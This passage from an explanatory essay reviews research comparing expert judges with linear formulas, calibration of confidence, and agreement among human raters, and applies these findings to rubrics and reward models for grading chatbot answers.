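The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which uses ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, so simply adding them up should work badly.

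Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas (86%) predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians whose ratings they were fitted to, but the average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31.

The lens model shows why. For the typical clinician, Re was 0.46, Rs 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. Inconsistency lowered this clinician's accuracy by about 0.07, while insight that the formula lacked raised it by nearly 0.05. The clinicians did see something in the patterns, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. In one group of 181 patients it was enough, and the clinicians' accuracy averaged 0.20, against 0.13 for their formulas.

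Goldberg also tested the formulas on new patients. Formulas built from half the profiles beat their clinicians 86% of the time on the other half, and formulas built from just 86 profiles, a tenth of the total, still did so 72% of the time. The result weakened with very little data. At one hospital with 200 patients, all 29 formulas beat their clinicians when Goldberg fitted them to every case, but only 62% did when he fitted 11 weights to 33 cases and tested them on the rest.

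A formula copied from the average rating of all 29 clinicians was slightly less accurate than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). Averaging had already removed much of the noise.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the experts did slightly better than their formulas. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick the 30 firms out of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the formulas fitted to their judgments about 72%. But several ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat their officers. The way a cue is measured can evidently matter as much as its weight. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80% right.

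### How large is the gain?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their formulas. Average C was only 0.05, so judges usually had little valid insight that a weighted sum left out. (These figures are from a working paper. The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.)

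The gain averaged 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts, whose C was higher (0.17, against 0.03 for novices). It was also larger when the experimenters gave judges the cues (0.10) than when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.05). A rater reading a chatbot's answer has to find the cues, so 0.05 is probably the better guide.

Several features of the data and analysis may have made the formulas look better than they are. About four fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, often with two or three cues. Many papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth then assumed it was zero, which gives the judge no credit for insight beyond the formula. They also calculated the formulas' accuracy from the lens model instead of testing it on new cases.

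Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, kept closer to real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. They covered 52 tasks from 35 studies, such as forecasting hail, bankruptcies and violence in hospital. The formula did better than the judges on 35 tasks, equally well on 6 and worse on 11, according to the paper's task-by-task results, although its text counts 42 gains. The average gain was 0.07, again larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03). Correcting for measurement error raised the estimate to 0.23 on the tasks with enough data, so the true gain may be larger.

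A formula fitted to crowdworkers' ratings may well be a useful improvement on the ratings themselves. For a specialist, the average gain is close to zero, and the formula's main attraction is that it costs almost nothing to run.

### What the copy keeps

A model of the judge removes noise and keeps bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) puts this in a formula. If σT² is the variance in true quality, B the variance due to the judge's biases and σε² the variance due to noise, then

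validity of the judge = σT / √(σT² + B + σε²)

validity of the copy = σT / √(σT² + B)

If the variances of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise are 1, 0.5 and 1, removing the noise raises validity from 0.63 to 0.82. Collecting more of the same judge's ratings won't raise it further, because the remaining error is all bias. If the pharmacist overrates warm answers, the formula will give warmth a positive weight and apply it to every answer. The calculation assumes that the copy reproduces everything systematic in the judge's ratings. A regression on a short list of cues can't guarantee this, and the expert's C measures what it loses.

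Copying an expert doesn't always help, as Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease shows. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, scored nine features of each and then rated overall severity. Dawes reports that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. Formulas copied from the pathologists did no better, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put the difference at −0.01. But when Einhorn fitted the weights to survival times instead, the pathologists' feature scores did predict survival. The pathologists had scored useful features but combined them badly, and the copied formulas combined them in the same way.

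A reward model is also a kind of model of the judge. It can learn patterns that Goldberg's formulas would miss, because it isn't limited to a weighted sum of a few listed cues. Like those formulas, though, it keeps any bias the raters share.

### Random and equal weights

Goldberg argued that a formula captures the expert's valid principles without their erratic behavior. If so, the expert's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this on five sets of data. They first standardized the cues, so that a test score in the hundreds and a grade average near 3 were on the same scale. They then drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, deciding in advance only whether each cue should count for or against. The table gives the correlations with the truth. Its last column is for weights fitted to real outcomes and tested on new cases.

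| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, 80 Illinois students judging | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, 41 Oregon students judging | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, admissions committee judging | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
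| Value of ellipses, set by a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both on every task. The judges' sense of how much each cue matters therefore seems to have added very little. The judges knew which cues to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and the formula applied that knowledge consistently.

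The admissions result is weaker evidence than it looks. The committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so their ratings covered a narrow range, which tends to lower a correlation.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. The outcome was the supervisor's later rating of job performance. Yu and Kuncel drew random positive weights 10,000 times, using either one set for all candidates or a new set for each.

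| | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One random set for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Random sets (one for all) that beat the experts | 76.8% | 100% | 100% |

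Yu and Kuncel's study is probably the closest of these to a rubric, because the same psychologists gave both the seven scores and the overall verdict. At Company B, their verdicts were about as accurate as weighting the scores at random, with new weights for each candidate. Using any one random set of weights for every candidate would have been more accurate. At Company A, the psychologists' verdicts were nearly as accurate as weighting the scores equally. The accuracy figures for the best possible weights are somewhat too high, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested those weights on the same people. They also had too few candidates per psychologist to tell whether some psychologists were much better than others.

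Yu and Kuncel still see a role for companies' assessors. One of their suggestions is to have experts choose the weights once and a program apply them to everybody, which is roughly what a developer does by having a doctor write a rubric.

### Why equal weights do so well

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, X and Y, on the same scale, and two doctors disagree about which is more important. One scores answers as 2X + Y and the other as X + 2Y. If the criteria are unrelated, the two sets of scores still correlate at 0.80. If the criteria correlate at 0.5, because careful answers tend to do well on both, the scores correlate at about 0.93. Switching from one doctor's weights to the other's would therefore change few verdicts. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how accuracy barely changes near the best weights.

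Weights matter more when criteria conflict. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the two doctors' scores correlate at only 0.50. Brevity and completeness probably conflict this way, so a rubric that rewards both needs more carefully chosen weights.

Equal weights also avoid overfitting, since there is nothing to estimate. Dawes says that one needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights do better on new cases. In his table, fitted weights predict better only for the psychiatric patients, with 861 cases for 11 cues. Equal weights did better for the graduate students' grades, with 90 cases for 10 cues. A rubric with ten criteria would need 150 to 200 answers of known quality, which few developers have for any one kind of question. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) says more generally that equal weights can do better when the error in estimating the weights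 is larger than the true differences between them. It adds that this doesn't show that linear rules do better in every new setting.

Equal weights can settle a dispute about values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue over particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They asked the experts only to rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the existing one, and the city adopted it.

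### When adding up goes wrong

These results depend on counting each cue in the right direction. Suppose two unrelated cues each correlate at 0.5 with quality. Adding them gives a correlation of 0.71. Giving one cue three times the weight of the other lowers this only to 0.63, but counting one in the wrong direction lowers it to 0. A rubric that gives a point for every reference counts references in the wrong direction if the model tends to invent them on questions it can't answer correctly.

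Some cues are good only up to a point. A two-line answer may be too short and a 2,000-word answer too long, and no single weight on length can penalize both. The usual remedy is to recode the cue, for example by giving a point for any length between 100 and 400 words. Dawes thinks people are most needed for choosing cues and coding them so that more is always better. Once the cues are coded this way, adding them up can approximate surprisingly complicated relationships. The value of each ellipse in his table came from multiplying its features in pairs, but the sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with that value.

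A sum copes much less well with a fatal flaw, meaning one fault that should outweigh everything else. Suppose someone with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, a drug that such patients take once a week. Taking the same dose every day can kill. A doctor writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Detailed answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take it once a week | 5 | 0 | 5 |
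| Mentions folic acid | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions regular blood tests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lists symptoms to report | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Warns about pregnancy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Advises on alcohol | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is clear and friendly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **15** | **9** |

The detailed answer tells the patient to take the drug every day, and it wins easily. With equal weights, it would win by six criteria to three. The rubric has a line for the fatal error and the grader filled it in correctly, so this isn't a broken-leg case. The mistake is letting points for folic acid and politeness offset that error.

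The doctor could raise the weekly schedule to more than 15 points, the total for everything else, so that no answer with the wrong schedule ever beats one with the right schedule. Karelaia and Hogarth call weights "non-compensatory" when each is larger than all the smaller ones combined. People were less accurate on tasks with such weights than with other weightings, at 0.51, and their formulas' advantage was larger, at 0.14. But those formulas had weights fitted to the judges, and equal weights can't express this kind of priority.

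A simpler repair is to have the grader first check for a list of dangerous errors, give zero to any answer that contains one, and add up points only for the rest. This is still a mechanical rule, so the methotrexate example is an argument against pure addition, not against fixed procedures. The list has to be short and specific, though. Yu and Kuncel warn that red flags make compelling stories, which leads people to see them too often and neglect everything else. Checking for "anything that seems unsafe" would bring back the holistic judgment that the rubric was meant to replace.

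A good average score can hide rare but fatal errors. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician was known to do better overall. He thought this was a poor reason to stop. He may have been right about a formula that only sorts patients into two groups, but obvious errors would be a good reason to stop using a formula if one of them could kill somebody.

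## When do experts judge well, and do they know when they are right?

An expert who overrules a formula improves on it only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. Experts can try to achieve this by overruling the formula only when they feel sure, which works if they are right more often when they feel sure. This is true of some experts but hardly true of others.

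### Measuring calibration

Suppose a pharmacist compares 100 pairs of chatbot answers about medicines, picks the better answer in each pair and states how sure they are. Specialists later work out which answer really was better. We can then group the judgments by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right:

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
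| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The pharmacist is overconfident at every confidence level, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest at the highest level. The gap averages 9.5 percentage points over the 100 judgments, which researchers would report as a calibration error of 0.095.

Under the Brier score, the squared penalty from the parole example, a right judgment made with 95% confidence gets a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one gets 0.95² = 0.9025. The last row has 24 right judgments and 6 wrong ones, so its penalties total 24 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025, or about 5.5. The other two rows total 10 and 6.6, so the average penalty over all 100 judgments is about 0.221.

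This score combines calibration with discrimination, which here means how well the pharmacist's confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. Let h be the overall share right, 0.67. For each group k, let c_k be the stated confidence, h_k the share right and n_k the number of judgments, out of N in total. Then

Brier score = h(1 − h) + Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − h_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(h_k − h)²

The first term is 0.221 and depends only on how often the pharmacist is right. The second is a penalty for poor calibration and the third is a credit for discrimination. Both are about 0.011, so they cancel. The pharmacist would have scored the same by claiming to be 67% sure every time. Those claims would have been perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't have distinguished right judgments from wrong ones, so a developer couldn't have used them to decide which judgments to check.

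Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. A developer with this table can read the pharmacist's "95%" as 80%, but relabeling won't separate the 24 right judgments in that row from the 6 wrong ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a doctor's estimates of each patient's chance of pneumonia, where discrimination again means telling sick patients from healthy ones.

### Forecasters, physicians and political experts

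Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public forecasts of rain since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on its routine forecasts and on experiments, and concluded that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably, which in their field means with good calibration.

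Physicians have done less well. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009), studied doctors at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The doctors were poorly calibrated and overestimated the chance of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how much more one symptom revealed than another, which is some of the knowledge that discrimination requires. The recent medical studies that compared doctors with statistical models showed a similar pattern.

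Doctors can also agree on a probability and act on it differently. In Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, most physicians seemed to have a probability cutoff above which they treated the patient as having pneumonia, but the cutoffs varied a lot among physicians. Two raters might likewise agree that an answer has a 5% chance of misleading somebody but vote differently because they disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

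Training improves some of a doctor's judgments but not others. In one study, 56 pediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chances of positive results for 392 chest x-rays and 595 throat cultures. Those with more training had better calibration and discrimination on the x-rays, but estimates for throat cultures did not improve consistently with training.

Political experts did worst. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected their long-term forecasts of political and economic events and published the results in 2005. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that these highly educated experts were no more accurate than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts. They argue that history can turn on chance events that nobody could have predicted. The twentieth century, for example, would surely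 have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been born girls.

### What skilled intuition needs

Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about intuition, but over several years they found that they mostly agreed.

Their account starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the person of something stored in memory, and the person finds the answer there. A nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way that someone notices a friend looks tired. On this view, an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what is happening or about to happen. The person must also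 have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues the nurses were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later used the cues to train new nurses.

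As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews, and felt that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling persisted. He later called this feeling the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. They explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. This is worrying for anyone who rates chatbots, because a fluent answer usually fits together well whether or not it is true.

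Studies of skilled intuition rarely compare experts with a formula, which leaves a gap in the account. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and compare them with less skilled people in the same job. A nurse can outperform every novice on the ward and still be less accurate than a weighted sum of the same signs. Now that the nurses' cues are written down, they might even make a good checklist.

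The account also risks being circular, because Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political events are unpredictable partly from experts' failure to predict them. To apply their first condition in advance, we need separate evidence that valid cues exist. Clinical research on bleeding provides that evidence for drug interactions.

### Which experts do well

James Shanteau had compared occupations in a similar way. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists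 because they do some parts of their work well and others badly. Auditors, for example, are better with hard figures, such as money owed to a company, than with signs of fraud.

The list of poor performers closely resembles the list of people whom Meehl and his successors compared with formulas. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that much of the disagreement over expertise arose because researchers studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who predict human behavior, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied people such as physicists, whose subject matter is stable, and each group generalized from its own sample. By the time of Larrick and Feiler's review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers largely agreed that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

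Kahneman and Klein interpret Meehl's results similarly. Most of his tasks offered only weak cues, and formulas do better than clinicians on such tasks because they detect weak regularities and apply them consistently. The studies don't show clinicians overlooking a strong, simple cue that the formula used. Formulas also tend to do better when a task is so predictable that a person's main risk is a lapse of attention. Experts therefore have their best chance between these extremes, where the cues are good but take skill to recognize.

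### Does rating answers meet the conditions?

The features that Shanteau associates with good performance give a mixed picture of the rater's job:

| Favorable feature | In rating a chatbot's answers |
|---|---|
| The object stays the same | Yes, for a finished text |
| The judgment is about things, not behavior | Partly. A bleeding risk is a fact about drugs, but whether a user will heed a blunt warning is a matter of behavior |
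| The problem is predictable | Yes for settled facts, hardly at all for advice about next year's share prices |
| The task repeats | Yes, though each new model makes somewhat different mistakes |
| Experts agree on what they see | Often not, even among physicians grading medical answers |
| The problem splits into parts | Usually, as rubrics show |
| Feedback is available | Seldom |

The lack of feedback is probably the most serious problem. A rater who picks answer A for the warfarin patient never learns what happened to anyone who followed such advice. Even if the rater did find out, it would be much later, and the outcome would depend so much on luck that it would reveal little about the advice. The rater would also learn about only one of the answers, since no patient can follow both. A rater could therefore judge thousands of pairs and become faster and more confident without becoming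 more accurate.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Raters could be misled in a similar but less harmful way if their employer scores them on how often they agree with their colleagues. If the colleagues all prefer warm answers, a rater will learn that preferring warmth is correct.

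Some raters are better able to check their judgments. A programmer can run the code, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. Software maintainers get slower feedback, since they may later have to deal with bugs in a change they accepted.

A pharmacist can recognize a dangerous drug combination without any feedback from the developer, because they learned to do so elsewhere. This skill may not extend to the rest of the verdict, such as whether a frightened patient would understand the answer. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. It encourages overconfidence because neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the skill ends. A single vote for A or B doesn't show which parts of the verdict were skilled, whereas a rubric at least lets a developer give each criterion to someone who is good at judging it.

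Good rules for judging model answers are also hard to build. Kahneman and Klein say that a useful algorithm needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a reasonable cost and conditions that won't soon change. Open-ended answers often lack a measurable outcome, which keeps developers from fitting a rule's weights as well as keeping raters from learning. New models may also change the conditions every few months.

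A developer could partly remedy the lack of feedback by mixing in answers with known errors and telling raters immediately which errors they missed. This should improve their judgment of similar errors, but it might do little for questions with no known answer.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how well experienced programmers judge whether a tool helps them. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with early-2025 versions of Claude.

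| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers still believed afterward that AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. They could nonetheless tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

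Feedback is a plausible explanation. Developers see how long each task took, so they can learn to forecast durations. But they do each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also reported that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake ease for speed. The trial could not establish whether this happened.

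Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI could add little. The trial was also small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown is probably also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. These figures probably understate the benefit. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity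 Experiment Design*).

Some evidence suggests that developers know something about where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial (TFD, 2026), put the speedup at 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This doesn't show that they predicted the size of the speedup correctly.

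More recent self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

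Newer models appear to be faster to work with. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models, so we can't compare it with what the developers in 2025 believed about working with and without AI.

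### How sure are raters of their judgments of model answers?

Few studies record raters' confidence in their judgments of model answers and compare it with their accuracy. Several others measure either confidence or accuracy, but not both.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) followed novice software engineering students through 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students called 82% of the outputs perfect and were less confident when they noticed minor flaws. But this compares their confidence with their own verdicts, not with whether the outputs were correct. A student who missed a bug and confidently called the output perfect would look the same in these data as one who judged correctly. The students reported major errors only five times, with an average confidence of 4.6 out of 5. They may have found serious mistakes easy to recognize, though five cases are too few to tell.

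People become more cautious on harder problems. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 48% of participants believed all the AI's results were correct on simple problems, 36% on difficult ones and under 5% on complex ones. The paper calls this pattern calibrated. The pattern is sensible, but whether the participants were calibrated depends on how many of the results were correct.

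The closest proper comparison of confidence with accuracy comes from a study of pictures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked ordinary people to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at 7. The paper calls this confidence well calibrated, which seems generous for a calibration error of 0.20, about twice that of the invented pharmacist. Practice made no clear difference, as accuracy was 63% on the first five pictures and 64% on the last five. Raters of text could well do worse, because an error in a drug answer may be harder to notice than an oddity in a picture.

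*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports a similar calibration error, 0.19, for people grading French exam essays, against 0.08 to 0.15 for the models it tested. These figures come from how the grades were distributed around each essay's expected level, not from how sure the graders said they were, so they are weak evidence about whether graders know when they are right.

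Direct tests of model graders have produced conflicting results. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three companies' models marked student work and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's ratings barely changed between assignments, averaging about 60 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors, and the other two were slightly more confident when their errors were larger. The researchers left the ratings out of their analysis.

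*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had more success with a grader called JEV. For pairs of answers, the confidence measure took into account JEV's verdicts with the answers in both orders. Over 4,850 judgments, accuracy generally rose with confidence. JEV's confidence also predicted the accuracy of another model, GPT-6, on the same items, which was 70% where JEV's confidence was lowest and 98% where it was highest. This suggests that the measure mostly reflects how hard an item is. A developer could use it to pass doubtful cases to a person. A second model would be a poor safeguard in the confident cases, because at the highest level of confidence the two models were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items.

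Some of the grader's apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key. When people rechecked 240 of the answers that JEV had judged for invented facts, only 10 of its 30 supposed errors on them were real. A developer who tests human raters against an answer key should expect the same problem, and should have someone recheck cases where a confident rater disagrees with the key.

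## How consistent are people's preferences between model answers, and what sways them?

Developers often lack a trustworthy answer key, but they can still check whether raters agree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Agreement doesn't show that raters are right, but if they often disagree, a single choice is weak evidence of which answer people in general would prefer.

### Raw agreement and chance

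Two raters who tossed coins would pick the same one of two answers half the time, so 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two pharmacists each sort the same 100 answers into safe and dangerous. Each calls five answers dangerous, but they choose entirely different ones. They agree on 90 answers, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

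In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked revised test items. On one question, they gave nearly every item the same label, so kappa was −0.01 even though they agreed 97.75% of the time. On another, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, because the two labels were about equally common.

### How often raters agree

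The best-known early figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and hired a separate group without the test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. *HREF* (2024) used university graduates with good records on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies.

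Later studies often used more qualified raters and longer pieces of work. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations and spent over an hour per comparison on average. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people compare replies in emotional conversations.

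| Raters | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, screened contractors | 72.6% | – |
| InstructGPT, unscreened contractors | 77.3% | – |
| MT-Bench, counting ties | 63% | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, leaving out ties | 81% | 0.62 |
| *HREF*, average of 11 kinds of task | 67.0% | – |
| *GDPval* | 71% | – |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |

The kappas for MT-Bench are calculated with chance agreement of one third with ties and one half without. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but professionals who spent an hour on a comparison agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors did in 2022. The professionals may have faced harder choices. Lv and colleagues, for instance, discarded weak reports and kept only the two best for each question. Their experts' agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35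 for the arts.

People can agree almost perfectly on narrower questions. In *MKA* (2026), three raters marked professional work against criteria such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time.

Much of the disagreement between raters is over whether to call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five raters were between a tie and a decisive choice. When both raters in a pair chose a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. A developer who forbids ties therefore probably records many nearly random choices as preferences.

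Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their experts' labels. Whether that bound holds depends on why the experts disagreed. If 43% of the pairs were clear to everyone and experts chose at random on the rest, they would agree 71.4% of the time, and no model could predict the majority vote more often than that. If instead each expert had about an 83% chance of recognizing the better report in every pair, they would agree about as often, but a model that always recognized it would match the majority of three experts in 92% of pairs. On MT-Bench, when neither side called a tie, GPT-4 matched human raters 85% of the time, more often than the raters matched each other.

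### Do people repeat their own choices?

People sometimes reverse their own preferences within days, so differences in taste between people can't explain all the disagreement in ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, so nobody was better placed to say which answer they liked. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first choices, and favored the same answer in 51 (68%). Their choice held in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). With so few cases, that difference could be chance. If it is real, developers who discard the strength of a preference lose information about which choices would last.

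Suppose a person has a stable preference in every pair, follows it with probability q and otherwise slips. They will make the same choice twice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 if q is 0.8. Two people with identical tastes who each made errors that often would also agree 68% of the time, which is close to most of the figures in the table. Much of the disagreement between raters could therefore be noise rather than differences in taste. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and people repeating a choice could also switch to a tie.

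In the same study, a weighted sum of about a dozen features, fitted to other participants' choices, predicted a new person's strong preferences 72.8% of the time, almost as often as the ten people repeated their own.

### Carelessness, taste and judgments made up on the spot

Raters can disagree because some are careless, because they like different things, or because they have no settled view and make one up when asked. A developer can partly separate these causes by repeating some pairs, rewording or reordering others, and mixing in easy pairs with known answers:

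| Cause | Same pair again | Reworded or reordered | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Choice often changes | Choice often changes | Often wrong |
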